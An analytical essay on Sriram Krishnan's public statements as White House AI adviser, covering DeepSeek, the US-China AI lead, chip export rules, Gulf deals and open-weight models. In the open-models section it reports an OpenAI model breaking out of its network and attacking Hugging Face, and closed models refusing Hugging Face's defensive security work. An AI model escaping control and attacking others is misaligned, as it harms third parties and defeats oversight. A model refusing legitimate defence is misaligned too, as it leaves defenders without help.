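# Sriram Krishnan's public statements on AI risk, China and open models as White House adviser

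## Krishnan's appointment and the arrival of DeepSeek, December 2024 to April 2025

Sriram Krishnan is an American technology executive and investor who served as Senior White House Policy Advisor on Artificial Intelligence in Donald Trump's second administration, from January 2025 to 30 June 2026. He helped write the administration's AI strategy, took part in talks on selling American AI technology abroad, and defended its policy at conferences and on podcasts. Much of what he said rested on the argument that the United States is in a race with China over AI, that it leads by less than many people assume, and that the government should therefore remove obstacles for American companies. He held a version of this view before he took office. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in the month he started, and he and his colleagues treated it as strong evidence for this view.

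### Career and office

Krishnan spent most of his career in product management. He worked on Microsoft's cloud platform, Windows Azure, before its launch, then on Facebook's mobile advertising business, and later led product teams at Twitter. In 2021 he became a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, where his investments included AI and he opened the London office. His product background shows in how he talks about the AI race. When an interviewer asked him in July 2026 whether America was really ahead, he responded by asking which models the interviewer and his clients used every day.

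Trump announced Krishnan's appointment in December 2024. Milken Institute's profile *Sriram Krishnan* places the post in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Michael Kratsios headed. Krishnan also worked closely with David Sacks, a fellow venture capitalist whom Trump had made his "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. He took the job after a conversation with Sacks, according to TBPN Digest's *Sriram Krishnan (White House AI Adviser) breaks down the US-UAE AI acceleration* (2025), a summary of an interview he gave that May. Krishnan thought the Biden administration was taking AI policy in the wrong direction.

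The contributions of Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios are hard to separate. Fortune (2025) credits Sacks and Krishnan with producing the AI Action Plan, the strategy the administration published in July 2025, but Kratsios was also an author. A former member of Kratsios's office told Statecraft, an interview newsletter, that the office took on a lead drafting role on the second or third day of the administration. Sacks did much of the early public talking about DeepSeek, and Krishnan made his fullest remarks on it later.

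Besides helping to draft the Action Plan, Krishnan was involved in writing the National AI Policy Framework, which set out priorities for Congress, and an executive order directing the federal government to challenge state AI regulations, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. Light regulation benefits firms that invest in AI companies, as his former employer does. That is a reason to check his claims against other people's, though it doesn't make them wrong.

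### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek, then little known outside the field, published the large language models V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Such models read and write text in tokens, which are small pieces such as fragments of words, and companies measure usage by counting them. R1 was a reasoning model, which wrote out intermediate steps at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced this approach a few months earlier with its o1 model. Campbell (2025), in *The Architects of AI Are TIME's 2025 Person of the Year*, explains that it takes more computing power and gives better results. The extra computing power is used for inference, which is the running of a trained model to produce answers, rather than for training.

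R1 was roughly as capable as o1. Both R1 and V3 are open-weight models, meaning that DeepSeek published their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone could download the models for free and run them. Officials often call such models "open source", and Krishnan uses the two terms interchangeably, though strictly speaking open source requires a developer to release more than the weights. DeepSeek also launched a free chatbot app, which soon topped the app store rankings.

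The Biden administration had used export controls, legal limits on selling certain goods or technology to foreign buyers, to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. DeepSeek further alarmed American officials by saying it had managed with less powerful ones. US stocks lost more than $1 trillion in value on Monday 27 January, according to *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025). Days earlier, Trump had announced Stargate, a privately funded plan to spend $500 billion on AI data centers. Robert Trager of Oxford University told Meyer that investors were now wondering whether a "fast follower" could capture most of the gains without paying to develop the most advanced AI.

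Much of the panic was about a cost of less than $6 million, a figure that many people misunderstood. Meyer gives it as the cost of R1, but it is for V3, the earlier model on which DeepSeek built R1. Fist (2025), in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, puts it at $5.6 million and describes it as the cost of computer chips for training V3. It excludes the research and experiments before the training run, and it doesn't measure the cost of inference. Some observers also suspected that DeepSeek had more advanced chips than it admitted.

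Fist directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a think tank. In April 2025 he acknowledged to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives that V3 had probably been cheap to train. He calculated that, on the type of chip DeepSeek had, training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of similar ability from the American company Anthropic, would have taken about 20,000 chips running for three months. V3 would have taken about 2,000, a tenfold saving. But the cost of reaching a given level of performance was already falling about fourfold a year across the industry, so Fist concluded that V3 "wasn't too far off" the trend.

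This seems a little generous to the American side, going by Fist's own numbers. He put eight months between the two models. If training costs fall fourfold a year, eight months should make training about 2.5 times cheaper, and a tenfold saving would normally take about 20 months. If the estimates are right (the figure for Claude is an outside guess), DeepSeek was about a year ahead of the usual trend in efficiency, though behind in capability.

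### The guest-pass briefing and the "wake-up call"

Krishnan described his part in these events after leaving government, in an interview recorded on 28 July 2026 for *Inside White House AI Policy*, an episode of the legal podcast Law, disrupted. The White House called him in on what he described as his first day, a few hours before he was due to take the oath. People there, including the President, wanted to know what the new Chinese model was, why it was doing so well, and whether the Chinese could really do things so cheaply. He was not yet a government employee, so he went in on a guest pass to brief them.

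Campbell, writing in December 2025, tells much the same story, but dates it only to Trump's first week, when Krishnan was still waiting for his government badge. The exact day is uncertain, but senior officials needed someone to explain DeepSeek to them and turned to Krishnan before he had started work.

According to Campbell, the news about DeepSeek left Krishnan feeling "both vindicated and alarmed". For a year beforehand, he had been telling friends, colleagues and podcast listeners that the US had to win the AI race with China by building as fast as possible and cutting red tape.

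In the same article, Dean Ball, who also worked on the AI Action Plan, says of DeepSeek, "It was a wake-up call that we needed." People sometimes misattribute this line to Krishnan. The phrase was already in common use by then. Trump had called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry on 27 January 2025, and Sacks repeated it the next day.

Krishnan spoke more specifically about DeepSeek in the May 2025 interview. According to TBPN Digest's summary, he argued that America started from a strong position, because the leading chip designers and the top AI labs were all American, but that its lead was narrower than it had looked before DeepSeek. He said R1 had for a time been the only reasoning model that could compete with o1. This was a striking concession from a White House adviser, because it put a Chinese startup ahead of every American company except OpenAI in what was then the newest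 kind of model.

### How narrow was the lead?

Within days, Sacks said in an interview reported in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* that the American lead was an estimated three to six months. He said R1 was comparable to o1, which had come out about four months before. Fist told Congress that DeepSeek was about eight months behind.

These estimates measure different things. Sacks compared the two companies' reasoning models and counted from o1's release. Fist compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and counted from when Anthropic reportedly finished training its model, some time before its public release. A company's private lead is longer than its public one, so Fist's method tends to give the larger number. Neither figure is much help in predicting how long the gap would last. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, offered a looser estimate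 of that in March, when it said it was "unrealistic" to expect a lead of more than a year or two, as Lim (2025) reported in *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S*.

Krishnan's claim that the lead was narrow therefore seems well founded. Nobody in this group thought the US was several years ahead. People had believed that before DeepSeek, according to Sacks in Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*. In July 2026 Krishnan still said that America was in the lead but "we don't have a big lead".

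Fist thought it was misleading to call DeepSeek a "Sputnik moment", as some had, after the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957 to the shock of the American public. Sputnik was a leap in capability, while DeepSeek had roughly matched American models from the middle of 2024. The Soviets had also built their technology themselves and kept it secret, whereas DeepSeek published its models, trained them on chips from the American company Nvidia, and used an architecture that researchers at Google had invented. Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, in this case OpenAI's. OpenAI replied that Chinese companies, among others, constantly tried to distill American models, though the statement that Fox News printed did not mention DeepSeek by name.

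Fist still considered DeepSeek a concern because China was now distributing models close to the frontier "globally, fast, and for free". By his figures, people had downloaded DeepSeek's models over 12 million times, compared with 24 million downloads for models from Meta, then the main American company releasing open weights.

### From a narrow lead to fewer rules

From all this, Krishnan concluded that the right policy was to "let Silicon Valley cook", a phrase he borrows from Sacks. There is a reasonable argument for it. If the lead is only four months, a rule that delays American releases by one month uses up a quarter of it, while the same delay would hardly matter to a country several years ahead.

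Whether American rules had caused any such delay is much less clear. Sacks said DeepSeek proved Trump right to revoke President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, since China had put no similar restrictions on its own companies. Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies, so DeepSeek had caught up while facing rules of its own. The Biden order required some developers to share safety test results with the government. When Krishnan looked back in 2026, he named no American model that the order had delayed. Sacks gave another explanation on Fox News, that American companies had become complacent and wasted time on diversity initiatives. If so, the companies had caused the problem themselves, and repealing a reporting requirement would do little to fix it.

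Krishnan's later account of the Biden years is also imprecise in places. He said that the previous administration had "purely focused on existential risks", but one of Biden's last AI orders aimed to get large data centers and clean power built, and Trump left it in force when he revoked the safety order. Krishnan also said that the order Trump revoked in his first weeks had kept American technology from allies. A separate measure, the diffusion rule, did that by limiting chip sales to most countries, and the Trump administration did not drop it until May 2025.

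Fist concluded from the same events that the government should do more. DeepSeek's founder had said that his company's problem was never money but "the embargo on high-end chips". Fist took this as a sign that export controls were working, and called them the main and perhaps the only obstacle to China catching up. Others thought DeepSeek showed that the controls were futile, because they had pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer that it was too early to judge, because the controls had cut China's training capacity by only 10 to 15 percent so far and might need another year or two to have a substantial effect.

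Fist also thought Washington had no excuse for being surprised. DeepSeek had published its research and was known to rely on American chips, yet the government's first reaction was based on the company's own account of its work. He recommended a permanent team of technical experts to assess foreign models before they made headlines. Krishnan's guest-pass story fits this diagnosis, although he tells it to make a different point. The White House had to wait for a new hire to explain a published model, and cutting regulation would not have changed that.

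Both men still want the world to choose American models, and both want the US to build more energy supply for AI. They disagree about whether DeepSeek was a reason to reduce government control or to improve it. The evidence from early 2025 seems to me to favor Fist on that question, because DeepSeek's rise showed that the US lead was small but offered little sign that regulation was the reason.

### The Paris summit

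In February 2025 Krishnan traveled with Vice President JD Vance to an international AI summit in Paris, the new administration's first chance to present its AI policy abroad. Vance gave the speech, and Krishnan says he spent the rest of the day with ambassadors, many of them angry that the US would not sell their countries its technology. He says they complained that they were allies, helping America in one situation or another, and still couldn't buy something an American teenager could get.

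He did not name the ambassadors, and he was recalling the conversations almost a year and a half later, while defending a policy he had helped to make. Foreign governments that want to buy chips also have reason to complain about limits on sales. Still, the meetings seem to have mattered to him. He had gone to Washington proposing to free American companies at home, and in Paris he heard a case for freeing their sales abroad as well.

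## The diffusion rule, chip sales and the export of American AI, May to September 2025

The ambassadors in Paris were probably objecting to the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published in its last days in office, in January 2025. In the months after the Trump administration turned against the rule in May, Krishnan explained in public that the administration instead wanted most of the world to run on American chips, models and applications, which he calls the American AI stack.

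### How the diffusion rule worked

The rule sorted countries into three tiers, as the law firm Jenner & Block explains in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The first tier consisted of eighteen close allies, including Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which could buy chips almost without limit. Most of the world was in the second tier, where the rule capped purchases. A data center company could get a higher cap by meeting strict security and reporting standards, and a government could get one by reaching an understanding with the US government. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, were in the third tier and could not import advanced chips.

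The rule was also the first export control to cover the weights of the most powerful models. It barred anyone from sending them to third-tier countries. Elsewhere, only companies based in first-tier countries could store them, and only in highly secure data centers. Open-weight models were exempt.

The Biden officials who wrote the rule wanted to stop China from getting around existing controls. They were also responding to countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which wanted large numbers of chips and had their own foreign policy interests. The officials also wanted most AI computing to stay in the US and allied countries. If a first-tier company had permission to build above the caps in second-tier countries, it had to keep 75 percent of its AI computing power in first-tier countries.

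In April 2025, seven Republican senators asked the Commerce Department to withdraw the diffusion rule. They argued that countries facing limits would turn to "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes, which is also Krishnan's main argument.

That case is stronger for some allies than for others. Poland, a NATO member, was in the second tier and had reason to be annoyed. But in his July 2026 interview with *Law, disrupted*, Krishnan included the Five Eyes intelligence alliance among the allies that had gained access under Trump. The US's four partners in that alliance, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, were already in the first tier.

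Biden's AI safety order, which Krishnan blamed for the allies' trouble, does not seem to have been about chips either. When Michael Kratsios described the order in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), he complained about its limits on testing models before release and did not mention allies' access.

### The slow rescission

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, announced that it was rescinding the diffusion rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The bureau told its staff not to enforce the rule. It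 also warned companies about using AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei and about letting customers use American chips to train Chinese models.

Despite the headline, Commerce had only promised to rescind the rule and replace it later. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) added that the policy of not enforcing it was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress.

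Commerce had by then tried once to replace the rule. It sent a final rule for White House review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that the draft would have required investment from foreign companies, and that an official had told Reuters the draft never got past an early stage.

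The formal rescission took effect on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the announcement and more than four months after Krishnan left. The new rule, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), removes most of the diffusion rule, including the controls on model weights, and restores the older license requirements for riskier countries. It adds license requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies there. It also restricts data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

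The tiers have gone, but this is hardly the "much simpler rule" that Commerce had promised. All five of the added countries had been in Biden's second tier. The administration had complained about treating friendly countries as second-class, but it singled out several of them because it too was worried about chips reaching China.

### The Gulf deals

Trump visited the Middle East in May 2025 and signed an AI partnership with the UAE. Krishnan defended it a few days later in the interview that TBPN Digest summarizes. He thought press coverage had missed the most important term, which was that the Gulf investors would have to fund a megawatt of data center capacity in the United States for every megawatt they built in the UAE. He said this would be new money, not relabeled earlier commitments.

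American companies would also run and maintain the vast majority of the chips in the UAE. These could include smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Crusoe, as long as they accepted the security rules. Every chip would come with some form of physical verification, and controls on remote access would keep out users from "countries of concern", in practice mainly China.

Krishnan's larger argument was that exporting American AI would lock customers in. He compared the American stack to Microsoft's Windows and Office, which customers find harder to leave the longer they use them. A country that had bought American chips, tuned its models to run on them and built applications around those models would find it very expensive to switch to a Chinese alternative. He wanted rich allies to adopt the American stack before those alternatives matured, and he described the UAE deal as a template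 for others.

The obvious objection is diversion, the resale or smuggling of chips to buyers who aren't allowed to have them. Jenner & Block noted that China was reportedly still smuggling chips when Commerce announced the rescission. Krishnan argued that physical checks made diversion from the UAE impractical. His argument seems reasonable for large data centers under American management, since an operator can count its servers. It is less reassuring as a template for other countries, which might not accept American operators or inspections.

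Remote access is a harder problem because a Chinese company can rent time on a chip over the internet, and checking that the chip is still in its rack does nothing to prevent this. The diffusion rule had partly addressed the problem by discouraging cloud companies from renting out computing power for Chinese AI development. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* warned soon after the May announcement that dropping the rule appeared to have reopened the loophole.

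Krishnan's answer for the UAE was the controls on remote access, but those were terms of one partnership and did not bind data centers in Malaysia or Singapore. The November 2026 rule requires a license for advanced chips if the seller knows they will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of "total processing performance". Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, is rated at about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

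John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule and said China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). If so, the Trump administration did not create the gap, but left it open for eighteen months after setting aside a rule that would have narrowed it. Krishnan's departure didn't prompt the change, which Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that Huang had resigned as chief executive days earlier after acknowledging an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center business that Nvidia supplies.

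Krishnan was also accepting that a larger share of new AI computing capacity would be overseas, in exchange for Gulf investment in the US and American operators in the Gulf. The new ratio was one megawatt in the US for each megawatt in the UAE, whereas under the diffusion rule a company using its special permission could have at most a quarter of its computing power outside the first tier. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because the old one covered everything a company owned and the new one covers only new investment. Krishnan said Gulf customers mostly wanted inference, for uses such as health care and education, rather than training large models. That makes the trade less worrying, although the same chips can often do both.

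### The Action Plan and the export order

At Politico's AI & Tech Summit on 16 September, Krishnan summarized the three aims of the July 2025 AI Action Plan (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership*, 2025). The first was to "build our infrastructure", meaning data centers, computing power and the energy to run them. The second was innovation, which meant giving American model companies the capacity and resources to compete. The third was to "make sure the world is using the American 'stack'".

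Krishnan's version of the third aim leaves out the promise to strengthen export controls, which was also in that part of the plan. He had given export controls more weight in May, when he told TBPN Digest's interviewers that the plan would have a "promote" side and a "protect" side. By September his summary was almost entirely about promotion, though he did say that the government had to keep some sensitive equipment away from adversaries.

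Trump signed an order on exporting the American AI stack alongside the plan. At the CSIS event, the interviewer asked why American companies needed the help when foreign customers already wanted to buy from them. Kratsios said that in Trump's first term he had tried to persuade other governments to remove Huawei's telecommunications equipment. He had thought the Western equipment was better, but the US could not offer it in a convenient package with financing. He thought a technology minister in a smaller country would have the same trouble choosing chips, a cloud provider, models and applications separately.

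The order therefore encourages companies to offer all of these together. It also directs government lenders, such as the Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation, to prioritize AI exports. Kratsios said these lenders knew how to finance airplanes and ports but had little experience with AI.

It is unclear what the export program has delivered. Signing ceremonies and investment pledges aren't evidence that a country bought an American package it would otherwise have refused. Krishnan attended the signing of a technology deal with the UK in September 2025, but by December the US had paused its commitments because of British food safety rules, online safety rules and digital taxes, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

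That episode supports a criticism in *A Strategy of Extraction*, an essay from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. The essay argues that the plan's international section in practice means pressing allies to adopt American AI, with little real cooperation on innovation or enforcement. Allies may well want American technology, as Krishnan says, but they may also hesitate to depend on it if Washington uses access as leverage in unrelated disputes.

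### "The metric is market share"

The day after the Politico event, Krishnan told an Axios summit that "the metric is market share" for judging who was winning the race with China. According to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, he meant share of the whole stack, and he thought counting the tokens that models produce might be one way to measure it. He also described the race as a "business strategy", in the words of Axios (2025).

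Krishnan deserves credit for naming a metric, since most people who talk about an AI race never say what winning would involve. But a stack has several layers, and the leader by that metric can differ from one layer to the next.

Suppose a Brazilian hospital downloads a Chinese open-weight model, such as one of DeepSeek's, and runs it on Nvidia chips through a Brazilian company's application. The hospital generates every token with an American chip and a Chinese model, so it counts as an American success at the chip layer and a Chinese one at the model layer.

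The same thing can happen across a whole country. Imagine one that produces 100 billion tokens a day:

| Model | Chip | Tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| American | Nvidia | 50 billion |
| Chinese | Nvidia | 40 billion |
| Chinese | Huawei | 10 billion |

The American share is 90 percent by chips and 50 percent by models. If Nvidia sold enough extra chips to produce another 50 billion tokens a day, all from Chinese models, the American share would rise to about 93 percent by chips and fall to 33 percent by models. Krishnan told the Politico audience that he wanted the world to use neither Chinese models nor Chinese chips, so by his standard this sale would be both a gain and a loss.

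Whether chips or models matter more depends on the purpose. Chips matter more for Nvidia's revenue. But Kratsios worried that governments would put tax and health records into models made by an adversary, and a high market share for Nvidia doesn't prevent that. Krishnan's lock-in argument also seems stronger for chips than for models, because the hospital in the example could replace its Chinese model with an American one on the same machines, and a hospital with an American model could switch to a Chinese one just as easily.

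Reasoning models write many more tokens than others to answer the same question, so a country could increase its share of tokens by using wordier models. Outsiders also can't easily count the tokens from a model that an organization has downloaded and runs privately. Axios considered the measure aspirational, particularly for Chinese systems. Even a perfect count would show how widely people use each country's AI, not how capable its best models are, which may matter more for military purposes.

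### Selling chips to China

The two layers conflict most directly in China, where American chips mostly run Chinese models. In August 2025 the administration made a deal to let the American companies Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips there in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Krishnan called the reason "very simple" and said the deal would increase America's share of the AI market, as Whitford (2025) reported in *Sending AI chips to China gives US key market share*.

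He stressed that the chips were older ones, such as Nvidia's H20, and that the US was keeping its newest, the Blackwell generation, for itself. "We're not giving them our best," he said at the Politico summit. He also said the quantities were too small to matter much, and contrasted them with Elon Musk's plan to have a million Blackwell chips running by early 2026.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spoke at the same Axios summit as Krishnan and called the sales "mortgaging our future as a country". He thought chips might be the only advantage the US still had, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). He also argued that the sales could reduce the American share of the stack, which was Krishnan's own standard, because even older chips help Chinese companies improve models that compete with American ones worldwide.

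Krishnan countered that every Nvidia sale takes revenue from Huawei, which needs the money to develop better chips. Lisa Su, who runs AMD, took a position closer to his. She agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls but saw an opportunity in spreading American technology. Neither Su nor Amodei is a neutral witness, since her company sells chips and his competes with Chinese models.

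Chip sales to China probably both help Chinese AI developers and take business from Huawei, and the dispute is over which effect is larger. Both effects grow with the number of chips sold, which is a problem for Krishnan's argument. He can't answer Amodei by relying on sales being small and also argue that they will weaken Huawei, because sales large enough to hurt Huawei would give Chinese developers a great deal of extra computing power.

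He could still argue that Chinese companies would otherwise buy the same computing power from Huawei, so American sales would do little harm and would take money from a rival. That argument holds only if Huawei could make enough good chips. DeepSeek's founder had named the chip embargo as his company's main problem, which suggests that Huawei could not make enough in early 2025.

Around the time of the summit, Beijing told China's big technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips. Axios suggested that Chinese officials might have accepted Krishnan's reasoning, and the order is consistent with his claim that American sales hurt Huawei. But it also limits what his policy can achieve, because the US cannot win market share from customers whose government forbids them to buy.

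The 15 percent cut is hard to reconcile with either side's reasoning, because a payment doesn't make the sales safer if they endanger national security, and it leaves the American sellers with less to invest if the aim is market share. Mario Morales, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told Fortune (2025) that the deal showed national security "is not really the issue" with export controls. He expected some companies and countries to reconsider their policies. The Biden administration had worked hard to persuade allies to restrict their chip sales to China, and it is more awkward for a government to ask for this while taking a share of the proceeds from its own companies' sales.

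In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government's cut rising to 25 percent. The H200 is a generation older than Blackwell but several times as powerful as the H20, so the gap Krishnan had described in September became much smaller.

Policy on the newest chips has since tightened. At the end of May 2026, BIS confirmed that sellers need a license to supply chips such as Blackwell to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is located, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Chinese companies may previously have bought these chips abroad without licenses, though Trump officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap in the rules. With the November rule on remote access, Chinese companies now face limits on buying the best American chips at home, buying them through foreign subsidiaries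 and renting them in large numbers overseas. It is unclear how many of the older chips they are still buying.

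## Open models, from July 2025 to late 2026

Krishnan wanted American models to spread around the world along with American chips, but by 2025 many of the best open models, which people could download for free, were Chinese. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 therefore called for strong American open models.

### Why the Action Plan favored open models

The plan's text, in ETO AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gives several reasons for supporting open models. Startups can build on an open model without depending on the company that made it. Businesses and governments with sensitive data can run it on their own machines. Researchers need access to a model's weights and training data for rigorous experiments. Nextgov's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and ‘ideological bias’* (2025) quotes the plan's geopolitical reason, that open models "could become global standards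 in some areas of business" and in research.

The point about researchers applies to fewer models than the plan implies, because most developers release the weights but not the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

Krishnan stressed the geopolitical reason for open models at the Politico summit in September 2025. In his July 2026 interview with *Law, disrupted*, he spoke more about what customers want. He said companies may use the best closed model for their hardest tasks, but for the rest they want lower costs, more control and the freedom to customize.

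Foreign governments have similar motives. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) argues that Chinese open models attract countries that worry about their sovereignty and don't want to depend on a contract with an American provider. That motive conflicts with Krishnan's other argument for exports, that customers would find the American stack hard to leave. A country that downloads an American open model can keep using it whatever Washington does. The model may keep a Chinese competitor out, but it gives the US much less leverage than a cloud contract would.

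The Biden administration had been less hostile to open models than Krishnan suggests. Its 2023 order said little about them beyond including them in testing rules for the largest models, and a later Commerce Department report was far more positive, according to Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. The Action Plan gave open models much more prominence, but it left the decision to release a model to its developer and mostly proposed making it easier for startups and academics to get computing power.

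### The danger of releasing weights

A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, block a customer, fix a flaw or withdraw the model. The developer of an open model can't do any of this to copies that people have downloaded. Anyone with a copy can also retrain it to remove its safeguards, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says would cost a few thousand dollars in computing for one recent Chinese model.

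That model came from Zhipu, a Chinese company under US trade restrictions. In September 2026 an American developer reported that it could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered in April to be too dangerous for general release. As recently as July, British and American government testers had found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was significantly worse at cyber tasks than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The House committee also cites public reports that an attacker used a DeepSeek model to help break into several South Korean banks that fall.

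The usual reply is that if American companies keep their models closed, the world will build on Chinese ones instead. Criminals can already download Zhipu's model, so an equally capable American one would give them little they don't have. This is a good argument as long as American open models are no better than Chinese ones. But Krishnan wants America to "win" on open models. If that means releasing more capable ones, the argument fails, because attackers would get the improvement too. The argument is stronger if winning means offering a cheaper or more convenient model of about the same ability.

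Krishnan also argues that open models help people defend against cyberattacks. He cites a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of OpenAI's network and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models. By his account, Hugging Face tried to use the leading closed models in its response, but they refused because the work looked like hacking. The company then used a Chinese open model, which "did a great job". Krishnan would have preferred it to be an American one.

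The incident does show that excessive refusals can hurt defenders. Closed developers could fix that by giving trusted security teams access to less restricted models, though a small organization might not get approval in time. Attackers can also use the same open model without being refused.

Kimi K3 set off a debate in Washington about banning Chinese open models. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed a ban. More than 200 organizations, including OpenAI and Google, signed an open letter in favor of open weights, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. Anthropic did not sign. It also opposed a ban, but wanted mandatory safety testing before the release of any sufficiently capable model.

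Dean Ball, who had worked on the Action Plan and was now at OpenAI, was much gloomier. He wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism" (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*).

The administration did not impose a ban. The AI framework it released that summer relied on voluntary cooperation with developers and left out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). That protects American open developers from new rules but does not address the Zhipu problem. Anthropic's proposal would only partly solve it, since a Chinese company could skip an American test and publish its weights.

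### Did California try to ban open source?

In the July 2026 interview, Krishnan said that SB 1047, a California bill, had "essentially tried to ban open source across the country". He said the bill would have made open models illegal in practice because chief executives would have had "personal criminal liability" for what happened. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

The bill that Newsom vetoed covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and $100 million to train, along with expensive modifications of them. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass casualties, and be able to shut their models down. The state attorney general could have sued violators for civil penalties, but the bill contained no ban or criminal penalties. DeepSeek's V3 was cheap to train and fell far below the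 threshold.

Krishnan's claim about criminal liability is probably based on an earlier draft of the bill, which required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. An executive could have faced prosecution for knowingly lying to the state, but not for someone else's misuse of the company's model. Legislators removed the perjury provision in August 2024, before the final votes.

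Opponents also said the shutdown requirement was a "kill switch" that would destroy open-source AI. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, calls this false. The final text supports the blog's view, because the requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled.

Open-model developers had a better objection, which was that a developer's duty of care also covered modified versions of its model, unless the person modifying it spent more than $10 million on computing. If Meta had released a model above the threshold, it would have had to take reasonable care against changes strangers made on their own computers. Nobody knew how much care a court would consider reasonable, so a cautious company might have kept its largest models closed.

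The bill's supporters put this duty on the original developer because a rule that applies only to whoever modifies a model won't stop people who ignore it. *Astral Codex Ten* argues, for example, that a terrorist group that modifies a Meta model is unlikely to obey California's regulations.

Krishnan's claim goes well beyond what he could fairly have said, which is that SB 1047 might have discouraged American companies from openly releasing their most powerful models. The part about criminal liability is wrong for the version of the bill that Newsom received. Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz when the firm campaigned against the bill, so he had every opportunity to know what was in it.

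### What America released

OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in years, in August 2025, about two weeks after the Action Plan. The plan can't take much credit for this, because OpenAI had announced in March that an open model was coming. In a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, listed the most important open-weight models. These are the ones from July 2025 onward:

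| Release | Model | Developer | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | China |
| July 2025 | GLM-4.5 | Zhipu | China |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI | United States |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | Zhipu | China |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | China |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | China |

The list is one researcher's selection, and it leaves out some useful American models, including Nvidia's Nemotron series, Google's Gemma and the open models from Arcee AI, a smaller company. According to notes published by PodRocket, American open models have reached levels of adoption not seen since Meta's Llama 3 in 2024. Google's Gemma 4 models, according to the same notes, match or beat Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 models of the same size, although Qwen had been the default at those sizes for years. America therefore seems fairly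 competitive in smaller models, but it is weaker among the largest open models, which come closest to the best closed models.

In September 2025 Krishnan said that the US could build "an insurmountable lead" in AI, according to Broadband Breakfast. In July 2026 he called the Chinese open models "very, very good" and said American ones were "near the Chinese models, but probably not ahead". He hoped that Nvidia and newer American companies such as Thinking Machines and Reflection would change this.

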